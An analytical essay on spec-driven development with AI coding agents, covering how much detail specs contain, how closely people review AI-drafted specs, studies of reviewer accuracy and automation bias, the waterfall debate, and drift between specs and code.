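Another reply to Gonzalez is that short specs do leave important choices open, but the model can make them sensibly. A spec doesn't need to explain how to write a loop. Pavel Gurov, a developer commenting on Shape of Code's *Specification based programming* (2026), wrote that specs had grown quickly until early 2026 but more slowly since, because models had become better at inferring context and intent. Gurov also found that overlong specs made the output worse. Derek Jones, who writes the blog, instead expects specs to become as large and badly organised as source code, because cheaper implementation will lead people to ask for more functionality. Neither Gurov nor Jones gives measurements.

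Gonzalez argues that agents cannot reliably supply missing detail because they "are not mind readers". But Zietsman's experiments suggest that an agent's default is more likely to suit the requester when many other projects have faced the same choice.

Even good defaults can fail in a large program. If a spec leaves open *k* choices that matter, and each default independently suits the requester with probability *q*, the probability that they all do is *q*^*k*. With three open choices and defaults that are right 90% of the time, the result is acceptable about 73% of the time. With 50 open choices, even defaults that are right 99% of the time give an acceptable result only about 61% of the time. Real choices are rarely independent, but the result can still be unacceptable much more often than any single default is wrong.

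The main concession in this reply is that defaults are decisions nobody has reviewed. Prinz Software notes that people who let the model decide accept most of its choices without seeing them, so they can't confirm or challenge them. The model may also settle a question too early and rule out changes they would want later. *The Next Turn of the Spiral*, an essay on vibe coding, similarly objects that the developer never made these choices. If the online shop's agent decides to include cancelled orders in every export, the file may look fine, but the shop then has a policy that nobody there has considered.

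A tool can list its defaults, as Spec Kit does in its "Assumptions" section. A person can then review them, but the list makes the document longer again. Jones suggests having agents build several versions from the same spec and comparing how they behave, much as OpenAI did with Symphony. If one version's export includes cancelled orders and another's leaves them out, the spec is incomplete on that point. Like Kiro's comparison of translations, this method misses the gap when every version makes the same guess.

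Differences between builds also cause trouble after release. Lukaas Kruger, who founded a technology consultancy, told LeadDev that regulated organisations must be able to say exactly what code was running when something went wrong. That becomes very hard if every customer's agent builds a slightly different program. Jones recommends publishing at least one generated version with the spec, as a kind of checksum. Willison, in the same LeadDev article, considers publishing a spec with a detailed test suite that works for any programming language. The tests would give agents an oracle, as Bun's did, but somebody would have to write them.

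### How much implementation detail real specifications contain

Gonzalez looked closely at one spec. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check 1,000 documents from their 266 selected projects for requirements (what the software must do and when the result is correct) and, separately, for implementation detail (how to build it).

Nearly all the documents stated requirements, and an estimated 77.6% also contained implementation detail. The detail filled a section or more in 58.2% of the documents and only a line or two in about a fifth. Of the specs with implementation detail, 75% named specifics such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. OpenSpec and Spec Kit, the two most used tools in the sample, instruct users to keep implementation detail out of the spec and put it in a separate file.

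| Type of document | Implementation detail fills a section or more | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit specs | 88% | 1,286 |
| Kiro requirements | 75% | 877 |
| OpenSpec, current specs | 75% | 527 |
| OpenSpec, changes in progress | 55% | 334 |
| OpenSpec, archived changes | 40% | 292 |

The judging model had to support each label with a quotation, and 98.3% of the quotations about content matched the text. That rules out most invented evidence, but the labels could still be wrong. The definition of implementation detail was also broad, covering interfaces and data models. The requester may care about the exact form of an interface that other programs depend on, so some of this detail can be necessary.

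Agarwal and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that people add detail where they think the agent isn't capable enough or lacks knowledge it can't infer, such as a company's internal interfaces. One participant's team specified how to build something only where it thought AI had "very low capability". Another supplied error codes for an integration with a different system. Agarwal and colleagues expect that better models may need less detail to make up for limited capability, but companies will still have to supply the facts that only they know.

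The second explanation is that people can't cleanly separate what to build from how to build it, because requirements and design develop together. Swartout and Balzer made the same argument in 1982. The third explanation is that the tool determines where the detail goes. The large differences between tools fit this, and OpenSpec, whose archived changes have the lowest share, puts design in a neighbouring file that wasn't in the judging model's input.

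The finding fits Gonzalez's observation that specs come to resemble code, but only the first explanation suggests that agents need the detail to succeed. Most of these specs are short, but their length doesn't settle the question either, because the study didn't measure whether they were complete or how much code came from them.

Specs that name classes and files also go out of date sooner, because developers often rename or move them without changing what the program does. None of the participants mentioned this problem. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools keep the required behaviour in a lasting document and mark implementation sections as applying only to the current change.

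## How closely people read specifications drafted by AI

In spec-driven development, the person who approves an AI-drafted spec is usually the last one who can catch a wrong or missing criterion before the agent starts building. Critics suspect that this person doesn't read the draft very closely. If they are right, making specs easier to draft hasn't closed the specification gap, because the problems that used to come from unwritten requirements now come from errors and omissions that the approver missed in a long document.

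This criticism assumes that people read AI drafts superficially and that closer reading would catch the faults they miss. There is fair evidence of superficial reading, at least among individual developers. It is less clear that closer reading would solve the problem, because attentive readers also miss many faults.

### Who reads the whole draft

Agarwal and colleagues recorded how 19 of their 21 interviewees reviewed specs. They distinguished people who had built and released a spec-driven tool from people who had only used one.

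| How they reviewed specs | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read them in part or skimmed them | 1 | 6 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 1 | 4 |
| Not recorded | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 13 tool users therefore did not read their specs in full. Those who relied on agents had other models criticize the draft, asked a model to look for gaps, or asked it whether the draft addressed their concerns. These categories are rough. One user who mainly delegated review also described making the agent write a spec "which I read", and another worked in a team where a more senior engineer reviewed specs.

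The difference between makers and users may depend more on where people work than on how conscientious they are. People who read entire specs typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and technical leads reviewed them together. In one team, several people reviewed different sections, and in another, a technical lead had to approve the document. Someone working alone has no colleague waiting for comments and can skip a page without anyone knowing.

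Length also discourages reading. Several tool users found long agent-written specs hard to read, and one said that human attention had become the bottleneck. Some tool makers reported instead that specs saved attention, because reading a concise spec had replaced reviewing code, which one of them called "cognitively expensive". Both accounts can be true, because a spec saves attention if it is short and the developer reads it instead of the code, and adds work otherwise.

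Another interview study, *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), found the same pressure on reviewers of AI-written code. One participant described "the bottleneck clearly moving to review", and another estimated that checking a program the AI had written in one go took three to four times as long as generating it. Participants also described code that looked correct at first glance but was hard to check against the rest of the system.

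### What the records on GitHub show

What the interviewees said about their habits may differ from what they do, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs of review in their 266 selected repositories. They found that 98.3% of spec files had a single author, and that in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever changed a spec.

Comments on the specs were rare. The researchers found 1,731 comments attached to particular lines, and bots had written 68.5% of them. People had written the other 545, mostly as replies in threads somebody else had opened. Only 112 human comments started a thread, and these came from 31 repositories. In 210 of the 266 repositories, nobody had left any comment of this kind.

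These figures are weak evidence of how closely the author read the draft. GitHub records who saved a file but not who read it. A developer who corrected every line before saving the first version would leave the same record as one who accepted the draft unread. Colleagues may also have discussed the spec in a meeting or a chat. Reviewers can leave line comments only when a spec goes through a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the project. Some projects save their specs directly instead.

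The sample also leaves out private companies, where most of the team review that interviewees described took place. The records do show that a second person rarely left a visible trace on a public spec. That may be harmless in a personal project, where the author is also the requester, but in a project with many users, one person's blind spots may enter the criteria unchecked.

### A feature built with and without a specification

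In November 2025, the software consultancy Scott Logic published one developer's trial of Spec Kit, with timings that show how long it takes to read everything the tool produces. The developer deleted about 1,000 lines of code from an app for recording go-kart sessions, removing the pages for managing race circuits. The developer planned to rebuild this feature with Spec Kit and compare the effort with their usual method. The agent was GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

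The first of two increments turned each circuit from a text label into a record with a name, coordinates and notes, and provided pages to add, edit and delete circuits. The second used the device's location to select the nearest circuit and fill in coordinates. The usual method was to ask the agent for a piece of work small enough to review in ten minutes, try it out, and then read the code while the agent built the next piece.

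| | Spec Kit, first increment | Spec Kit, second increment | Usual method, whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Human time | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Lines of code | 689 | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Lines of Markdown documents | 2,577 | 2,262 | None |

These tools write their specs in Markdown, a lightly formatted text. Over both increments, Spec Kit took about 5.5 hours of human time, nearly 14 times as much as the usual method, to produce roughly the same amount of code. The second increment was less than half the size of the first but produced almost as many lines of documents, so the overhead did not shrink with the task.

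These numbers show how cheap drafting can raise the total cost. In the first increment, the agent spent about 20 minutes on documents, and the developer spent about three hours reviewing and adjusting them. That is roughly half a second per line to write and four seconds per line to read. If a document has *L* lines, each of which takes time *w* to write and time *r* to read, its total cost is

*L* × (*w* + *r*).

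An agent makes *w* tiny but leaves *r* much as it was. It also tends to increase *L*, because slow writing no longer keeps specs short. Suppose the developer could have written an adequate 50-line spec by hand at a minute per line. In those 50 minutes, the agent could write and the developer could read about 640 lines at the rates in the trial. The agent's draft would therefore save time if it were less than about 13 times the length of the handwritten one, but the actual documents were more than 50 times as long.

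People may skim to save time. At one second per line, the developer could have got through the documents in about 43 minutes instead of three hours. That is roughly the time the handwritten spec requires, but a developer who skims would presumably notice less.

The spec for the first increment contained five user stories, 18 functional requirements and eight assumptions. The developer found a few of the assumptions insightful. One was that existing session records would have to be converted to the new format, which a hurried requester could easily forget.

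Much of the rest repeated the code or gave needless background. One document described a program module in 444 lines, about four times the length of the module. Another justified using a component library that every other page in the app already used. The agent also argued for a particular style of interface because people at the track often wear gloves, a reason the developer regarded as fake context. A reader has to read through all of this to find the assumption about old records.

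The finished program didn't work at first, because the form for a new session never loaded the list of circuits. The developer pasted the error into the chat, and the agent fixed it. The mistake was in the code, so hours of reading documents could not have revealed it, and both agreed that the spec was not at fault.

The trial favoured the usual method in several ways. The developer had built the feature before and knew what it should do, so there were few requirements left to uncover by drafting a specification. The app was also a hobby project that one person could judge by using it. Both Spec Kit and the models have changed since the trial. The developer wondered whether the tool was meant for people who don't write or fully understand code. They might gain more from the user stories, but would find it even harder to review a plan full of code fragments.

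### Reading documents instead of code

Böckeler reached a similar judgment after trying Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. She used Spec Kit to attempt a medium-sized feature, a pop-up window that would summarise data from an existing dashboard. The tool produced many files, which repeated one another and the existing code, and she found them tedious to review. She never finished the implementation. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review the results, and would have felt more in control.

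Böckeler found Kiro easier because it produced only three documents, but far too wordy for a small bug. One of its user stories required the code to "handle edge cases gracefully", a phrase that a reader can approve without knowing which cases it covers. She concluded, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files."

She also doubted that reading the documents gave her much control, because the agents often departed from them. In one case, Spec Kit had researched the existing code and accurately described some of its classes. The agent later mistook these descriptions for new requirements and created duplicate classes, so a reviewer could have approved the notes and still received the wrong program. In other cases, an agent took one of the project's general principles much too far.

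Böckeler's report contains no timings, and she and the Scott Logic developer are both experienced programmers who read code easily, so they could review the code instead of a spec. A product owner who can't read code doesn't have that option. But neither trial supports the hope that a short review of intent can replace a long review of code, since both reviewers faced long documents and still had to deal with faults in the code.

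### Whether attentive readers find the faults

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether skimming is the whole problem, in which case a team could solve it by setting aside enough time. The study had 86 Python programmers review short postconditions written by a model. As in *CodeSpecBench*, these were conditions in code that must hold after a function runs.

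Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a description of its intended behaviour and a postcondition. For each function, they judged whether the postcondition was correct, rated how completely it covered the function's behaviour, and stated their confidence. They could assume that the function worked. The ten functions came from a set of 26, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

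The programmers judged 74% of the correct conditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, roughly four out of five.

An incorrect condition in this experiment was one that failed on at least one correct result. The 49% therefore measures how well people spot criteria that are too strict, not omissions. It still shows how little protection a review can give. Suppose a model writes 1,000 criteria, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment. They would approve 51 of the wrong criteria and 666 of the right ones, and reject the other 234 right ones. The share of wrong criteria would fall from 10% to about 7%.

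The completeness ratings are more relevant to omissions. Kaufman and colleagues compared them with an independent measure of how many planted bugs each condition could detect. The correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is so weak that a reviewer's impression of completeness would be a poor basis for approving a spec.

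One of their examples shows both kinds of fault. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's condition was that if the function answers yes, some pair of different numbers must be that close. The condition doesn't restrict when the function can answer no, so a program that always answered no would pass. It also excludes pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject a correct yes for a list that contains 3 twice and no other close pair.

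Explanations in ordinary English didn't help overall. Poor explanations reduced accuracy compared with good ones, and they raised average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. This is a concern for AI-drafted specs, which often come with fluent reasons for each decision.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten developers to think aloud as they worked, and they often compared the condition with the description clause by clause. This is a sensible way to check what is written, but it is less useful for finding a requirement that neither text mentions.

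The experiment differed from ordinary spec review in that participants read Python conditions that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written for somebody else's functions. About half of the conditions were wrong, which is probably more than a current model would produce. But the participants could compare each condition with a full description and a working program, and someone reviewing the spec for a new feature has neither. The results at least cast doubt on the assumption that thorough reading is enough. A person who reads half of a draft and notices half of the faults there will find a quarter of all the faults, and reading the whole draft would only raise that to half.

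*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people review a different kind of AI draft. In the experiment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, step in during its execution, or both.

People's involvement helped when the plan was flawed or the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. But it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result, apparently because wrong plans could look plausible. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse. Taking part also required more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. The tasks supplied the goals, so the experiment doesn't show how well people check a plan against their own goals.

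### Help from a model during inspection

A tired or hurried reviewer might ask a model for help. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested such help with 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence. The students inspected requirements for two simple video games, Arkanoid and Snake, in two sessions a week apart. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second. The two documents contained 40 and 39 requirements, about half of which had a flaw the researchers had identified in advance.

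With ChatGPT, the students took about as long but found the flaws less accurately. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about eight points lower. The uncertainty intervals for the two averages overlapped, so the evidence of harm is only suggestive. ChatGPT made almost no difference to how well the students judged whether the flaws they had found were serious.

In this study, students used ChatGPT to help them inspect requirements that researchers had prepared, so it did not test how people review AI drafts. The students looked for nine types of flaw, including subjective wording, vague pronouns, passive sentences and contradictory numbers, but missing requirements were not among them. Each requirement contained at most one flaw. Professionals with newer models might well do better.

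Students who began without ChatGPT also improved more between sessions, by about 12 points, compared with six or seven for those who began with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that early use of a model may slow learning, but every student also switched methods between the sessions, so with only two groups it is hard to separate slower learning from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

Broccia and colleagues suspect that the students delegated part of the inspection to ChatGPT instead of engaging with the text. This would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that this bias persists with new AI tools. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI system's errors less often when correcting them took extra effort.

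Spec-driven tools make it easier to approve a draft than to correct it. A user can approve a draft by continuing to the next step, but to correct it they have to work out what the requirement should be, change the text and have the agent update the design and tasks. Fixing an omission takes even more effort, because the user must first notice that something is missing. None of the experiments discussed here measured automation bias in people approving specs, but the conditions for it are present.

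### Reading only the parts that state intent

Supporters of spec-driven development can reply that developers were never supposed to read the whole spec. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that some parts of a spec matter more than others. The problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria state what the requester wants, and the rest is mainly context for the agent. By this standard, a developer who reads three pages out of 20 may be reviewing the spec properly.

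The Scott Logic figures partly support this reply. The developer spent only 15 minutes reviewing and adjusting the spec, then two hours reviewing the plan, and later thought the plan review might have been unnecessary. If the developer had read only the project principles, the spec and the finished code, the first increment would have taken about 50 minutes of human time instead of three and a half hours. That is still twice as long as the usual method needed for the whole feature, but the gap is much smaller.

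The interviews offer some further support for the idea that a person can concentrate on the criteria and ignore much of the rest. Eleven of the 21 participants set or checked the acceptance criteria or tests themselves. Two of those 11 described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Four of the 11 skimmed their specs or left the review to agents, and none of those four raised the problem. But the numbers are small, and people who don't complain about verification may not have discovered what they missed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show these practices prevented any defects.

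Selective reading also works only if the important decisions are where the reader looks. A rule against deleting a property with active leases is easy to find among the acceptance criteria, but a selective reader would miss it if it appeared instead as a detail of the data model on page 12. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools put the sections about intended behaviour first and highlight any later changes to the criteria. That would make selective reading safer, but the drafting model would still have to identify which of its choices were important.

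Leaving the review entirely to agents is harder to defend on these grounds because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do. (Whether a different model can find the first one's mistakes is a separate question.) Reading part of a draft can still prompt such decisions. Five participants said that an agent's draft had exposed gaps in their intentions, and only one of them read specs in full.

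### Reading with other people

Team review helps catch omissions because different people know different things. The shop's privacy officer might notice that the export spec doesn't restrict whose orders a file can contain, and its customer service team might remember the merged accounts. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a particular omission, at least one of them would notice it about 66% of the time.

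That calculation assumes that all three reviewers consider the same omission. If they divide the document into sections, each section may get only one reader, and nobody may check for omissions that belong to no section. Reviewers with the same background also tend to overlook the same things, and each may assume that someone else is reading carefully.

Interviewees from a few organisations reported benefits when specs passed between people in different roles. A product owner told one of them, "Now I see what my developers are doing." In developer-only teams, the benefit was modest, and the spec became one more document to review. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether teams found more omissions than individuals, so the case for team review rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that varied knowledge helps.

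### Deciding before seeing the draft

Another remedy is to have people commit to a view before the model's text can influence them. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to act before accepting its output. They argue that in spec-driven development, reading the spec is that act. But reading seems a weak version of it, since a person can read a plausible page without forming their own view.

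Broccia and colleagues advise organisations to keep models out of the initial search for defects and use them afterwards, for example to refine the reasons given for a finding. They suggest that students inspect by hand first, then use a model for comparison and discussion.

The same approach could work for drafting. Before seeing the agent's spec, the shop's manager could spend five minutes listing what the export must do and what must never happen. If the list says that no customer may see another customer's orders, the manager can look for that rule in the draft and find it missing. The students who checked drafts against Canadian food-safety law also had a separate source to check against. A five-minute list is a much poorer source than a statute and will omit anything the manager forgets, but it lets the manager start the review from their own requirements rather than the topics the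 model chose. The experiments described here did not test this method on specs.

Tools can also require more active approval. In *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built, which has up to four models write criteria for the same user story and displays their versions side by side. The user selects the criteria they want, edits them or asks for new ones, and then submits a final list. Nothing becomes final until a person takes this last step, which Abbasi and colleagues call ratification. The prototype also records each selection and edit.

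Comparing four sets of criteria may draw attention to an open decision, as comparing several builds from one spec may, but it also gives the user more to read. In Abbasi and colleagues' banking demonstration, the final list kept two similar criteria from different models about updating an account balance, even though the user had compared and selected the criteria.

Abbasi and colleagues state that ratification doesn't establish that the criteria are correct, or that everyone with an interest in the software agrees with them. They have not yet evaluated whether their workflow improves the criteria. The records could eventually show how often people add a missing constraint rather than just delete or reword what the models proposed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a more decisive comparison between criteria that people write, criteria that agents write and people review, and criteria that agents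 write and nobody reviews. The comparison would count how many defects the tests based on each set of criteria miss.

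## Requirements that appear only after building starts

Before reading the agent's draft, the shop's manager can list what an order export must do, but only for questions the manager has already considered. Some requirements don't exist yet, because the manager may not have formed a preference, or the shop may change its plans after the team approves the spec. The agent can only guess at a missing preference, and its draft can't include decisions the shop hasn't made.

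### How drafting helps people decide

Some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues found that drafting a spec with an agent made their own intentions clearer. The agent asked questions and wrote a draft, which the practitioners read and corrected. The draft let them see how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided. One participant reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Reddit users in the same study also valued tools that ask good clarifying questions.

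An agent's questions can reduce the specification gap in a way the earlier experiments don't capture. Suppose the agent asks whether cancelled orders belong in the export, and the manager, who had no preference before, forms one. The answer adds a line to the spec and also settles part of A, the set of results the shop would accept. If the agent had guessed silently, the same line might have appeared in the spec without anyone at the shop having decided anything.

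The evidence for this benefit is modest. It consists of what volunteers remembered about their own work, and a few participants found it a burden to put their intentions into words. Participants also revised their specs as they built and learned what they needed, and some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. One tool maker said that the more people create, "the better you'll become at knowing what you want to create". Brooks had recommended prototypes for much the same reason.

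The essay *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* explains late requirements by dividing a program's content into the logic of the subject and the arbitrary choices needed to represent it. For example, the rule that a loan is in default once payments are 90 days overdue is part of the logic. According to the essay, people usually don't understand this logic until they try to state it exactly and find that two rules conflict or that some case doesn't fit.

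One arbitrary choice in building a program is whether to store an interest rate as a decimal or in hundredths of a percentage point. Either format works at first, so two agents with the same spec may choose differently. But once the program has stored thousands of records in one format, every later version has to read that format or convert the records. Even a perfectly careful author could not have included this requirement in the original spec, because building the program created it.

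If people learn by making their ideas precise, they may learn less when a model does that work for them. Users still do some of it when they answer questions such as Kiro's, which ask them to choose between conflicting rules, but not when the model resolves the conflict in the draft without telling them.

### Whether the document or the thinking helps

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the advantage over vibe coding may come more from the developer stating goals before delegating than from the agent having a spec. Most participants said that specs made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. If stating goals is what helps, any practice that makes a developer plan before acting should help too, including the planning modes built into many coding agents.

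Fowler (2026) describes one such practice in *Fragments*. The developer Obie Fernandez had Claude build a knowledge-management application of nearly 13,000 lines. For most features, Fernandez insisted on test-driven development, which means writing a failing test, adding the simplest code that passes it, and then tidying the code. Fernandez argued that this kept a person involved, because nobody can write a meaningful test for something they don't understand. The developer still has to say what the program should do before the agent writes it, but only for one small piece at a time.

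To find out what helps, Agarwal and colleagues propose giving developers the same tasks under three conditions and repeating the comparison across model versions.

| Condition | Developer works out the goals in writing | Agent reads the spec |
|---|---|---|
| Spec written and given to the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Spec written but withheld from the agent | Yes | No |
| No spec | No | No |

If developers who write a spec do better than those who write none, and do equally well whether or not the agent sees it, the benefit comes from the thinking involved in writing it. If withholding the spec from the agent removes the whole advantage, the benefit comes from the document. Withholding it could also remove only part of the advantage.

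The condition in which the agent doesn't see the spec would need careful design, because a developer who has just written a spec will probably type a more detailed request and could repeat most of the spec in the chat. Researchers could set the wording of the request in advance, but then the clearer thinking the developer gained from writing the spec could affect only the later corrections.

To answer the question for AI-drafted specs, the experiment would also need a condition in which an agent drafts and follows a spec that no person reads. If this spec worked as well as one the developer had written, clearer human goals could not explain the benefit. If it worked no better than having no spec, a team that approves long drafts unread would be producing documents without getting the benefit of a spec.

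### The dispute over waterfall

Critics often call spec-driven development a return to the waterfall model, in which a team finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code and then the testing. The model is appealing because a mistake is easier to correct in a document than in a finished program. Atlassian's *spec driven development with rovo dev*, which promotes the company's own coding agent, makes the comparison approvingly, saying that in both approaches the outcome is better the earlier a team stops an error from spreading. But people notice some mistakes only when they see the program running.

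Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, a method built on short cycles and frequent feedback, objects that the descriptions of spec-driven development he has seen emphasise writing the whole spec before implementation. He finds it "bizarre" to assume that a team will learn nothing while building that would lead it to revise the spec. Fowler, who quotes Beck, agrees and adds that experimenting is how people build the understanding that a worthwhile spec requires.

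Beck's description fits some accounts of the practice, such as IBM's *What is spec-driven development?*, which defines it as writing and agreeing on a detailed specification before development begins. The description fits less well with the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, who kept revising their specs as they built.

Tool makers reply that the critics have misunderstood the method. According to Tessl's *Spec-Driven Development*, developers work in a loop, breaking a request into parts instead of specifying all of it at once. *The spec driven development triangle* (2026), a talk by the developer of a software library published without any code, describes a feedback loop among specs, tests and code and presents a prototype tool for keeping the three consistent.

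In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker writes that "the specification is the thing being iterated on, rather than the implementation". A developer who dislikes a result changes the spec, and an agent changes the program to match. Brooker writes that teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start of a project, and that discovering them, mostly through user feedback, is often one of the goals of development. People also have to resolve conflicts between requirements. Brooker calls specs "invariably incomplete" and advises against writing the whole spec in advance.

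Brooker and Beck agree that people learn while building, and Brooker explicitly accepts the weak version of the incompleteness thesis. Garner (2026), in *On co-specs and tri-checks*, thinks both camps are right. But the two camps still disagree about how long an agent should build before a person looks at the result.

For Brooker, the most important advantage of specs is that they let agents work alone for long periods, which is where Amazon sees the largest gains in speed. Long runs delay the moment when anyone can learn from the program. Suppose a team has an agent build *b* criteria in one run, and one of them, at a random position in the order, contains a mistake that people will notice as soon as they try the program. By then the agent will have built an average of

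(*b* − 1) / 2

later criteria, some of which may depend on the mistake. With 40 criteria in one run, the average is 19.5, while with runs of five it is two.

Long runs are less wasteful when code is cheap to produce. On average, 19.5 criteria follow a mistake in a run of 40, compared with two in a run of five. If all the later criteria need rebuilding, and agents make rebuilding ten times cheaper, a mistake in a run of 40 costs about as much to undo as one in a run of five used to (19.5/10, or 1.95, compared with two). This is a good answer to the old complaint that waterfall projects discover mistakes when they are expensive to fix.

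It answers Beck less well, because Beck's complaint is about learning. A team that builds 40 criteria in runs of five can try the program eight times and change what it asks for after each trial. If it builds all 40 in a single run, it learns from only one trial, however little work the code took. Which approach works better probably depends on how much of the task is still undecided. Abenhaïm knew exactly how the closed panel should behave, and revised only one interface decision after a three-day run. A shop that has never offered exports has more to learn from an early version.

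People also disagree about what they need to understand. Brooker treats the spec as the next step up in a long series of abstractions, like the earlier move from machine instructions to higher-level code. Fowler quotes a colleague, Unmesh, who says a team's ability to respond to change depends on "how deeply we understand the system we are shaping".

Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, sides with Fowler on this point and recommends reading the implementation as well as the plan. Eisele cites Dexter Horthy's account of teams that reviewed plans of up to 1,000 lines and treated the code almost like compiler output. They shipped more code, but then spent much of the time they gained cleaning up earlier poor work. When the code departed from the plan, engineers had to work out what had happened from the code anyway. This is one engineer's retrospective,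 not a measurement, but the departures matter because Brooker's reply assumes that the spec and the program continue to match.

### When the specification and the program disagree

Most of Agarwal and colleagues' participants reported that their specs and code had diverged. This happens mainly through implementation drift, where the agent departs from the spec while building, and spec decay, where someone later changes the code without updating the spec.

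The researchers illustrate the difference between implementation drift and spec decay with a spec that requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. It is implementation drift if the agent builds a 60-minute limit, and spec decay if the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes the code but not the spec. The table adds two other possibilities.

| What happened | Limit the team now wants | Limit in the spec | Limit in the program |
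|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation drift | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Spec decay | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The team changed its mind and updated nothing | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The team updated the spec, but the change never reached the code | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

An agent that compares the spec with the program finds 30 minutes in one and 60 in the other, whether the cause is drift or decay. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, such checks can show a disagreement but not which side is wrong. An agent that always trusted the spec would correct the drift, but in the case of decay it would undo a deliberate decision. If the team has changed its mind but updated neither the spec nor the program, the two still agree, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

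The checks can also miss real disagreements between code and spec. One tool maker said a command for verifying code against a spec worked about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues add that an agent may find code consistent with an ambiguous requirement because the wording allows several implementations. A spec that says sessions expire "after a reasonable time" is compatible with both 30 and 60 minutes.

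Participants blamed drift on their own instructions or on the model, and often responded by writing unstated conventions into a permanent instruction file. Those who saw decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specs, and either limited what their specs covered or linked them together. Decay is hard to prevent because, as one participant put it, a small change "might be related to 10 other features", each perhaps with its own document. Another participant said that emergency fixes leave no time for the spec-driven process, so the program's behaviour changes without an update to the spec.

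An agent can draft an update to an old spec in minutes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend tools that draft these updates from work tickets, prompts and code changes, with a person confirming the result. But agents also produce more specs, and each one that a team keeps can go out of date.

### What the revision records show

Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of the spec files in their repository sample had only one commit (a saved change in a project's history). This may mean that teams write a spec once and abandon it while the code keeps changing.

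The researchers explain why the figure doesn't prove this. In their histories, a file loses its earlier commits when someone moves it, and OpenSpec moves every change record when it archives a completed change. Developers can also combine several edits into one commit before adding them to a project. Conversely, a second commit may only correct a typo, so even a spec with many revisions can be out of date.

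Many of the files are also supposed to stay the same. An archived change in OpenSpec records something that has already happened, so nobody needs to revise it.

| OpenSpec document | Files with one recorded commit |
|---|---|
| Archived changes | 95% |
| Changes in progress | 84% |
| Current specs | 47% |

Archived changes make up 19,067 of the 36,890 files in the sample. Excluding them lowers the share of files with one commit from 81.5% to about 67%. OpenSpec's current specs are more relevant to decay because teams are supposed to update them. Of these, 47% had one commit and another 30% had at least three, so some teams clearly do revise them.

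Even the 47% may include many specs that are still accurate. The first project in the sample to adopt a tool did so in August 2025, and the researchers stopped collecting data in early July 2026, so no spec had much time to become outdated, and some features may not have changed at all. To measure how many specs became outdated, researchers would have to find cases where the program's intended behaviour changed and the spec didn't.

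### A changed rule that the tests missed

*Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a case that matches the last row of the session table. In a project built with IBM's coding assistant, Bob, Eisele changed a period in the design of a shopping-cart policy from 30 to 90 days. The code still used 30 days, and all the old tests still passed. The links between each requirement's identifier and the other documents also remained intact.

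The tests passed because they compared the old code with the old rule. In Eisele's words, "The new decision hadn't reached the assertions", which are the parts of the tests that state the expected results. The links didn't help either, because an identifier shows only that a requirement and a test belong together, and it stays the same when the number in the requirement changes.

This case complicates Brooker's reply to the waterfall charge. Brooker argues that specs stay in step with the implementation because most changes begin in the spec. Eisele's change began in the design but didn't reach the code or tests. We can't tell from one example how often that happens, and an agent clearly instructed to carry the change through might well have updated both. But someone who relied on passing tests and complete links would have had no warning that the code no longer matched the design.

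Tests can also miss a changed rule because they check the wrong times. Suppose a team raises its session limit from 30 to 60 minutes. One test checks that the session is still open when a user returns after 20 minutes, and another checks that it has expired after 90. Both pass under either limit, so only a test between 30 and 60 minutes can detect the change.

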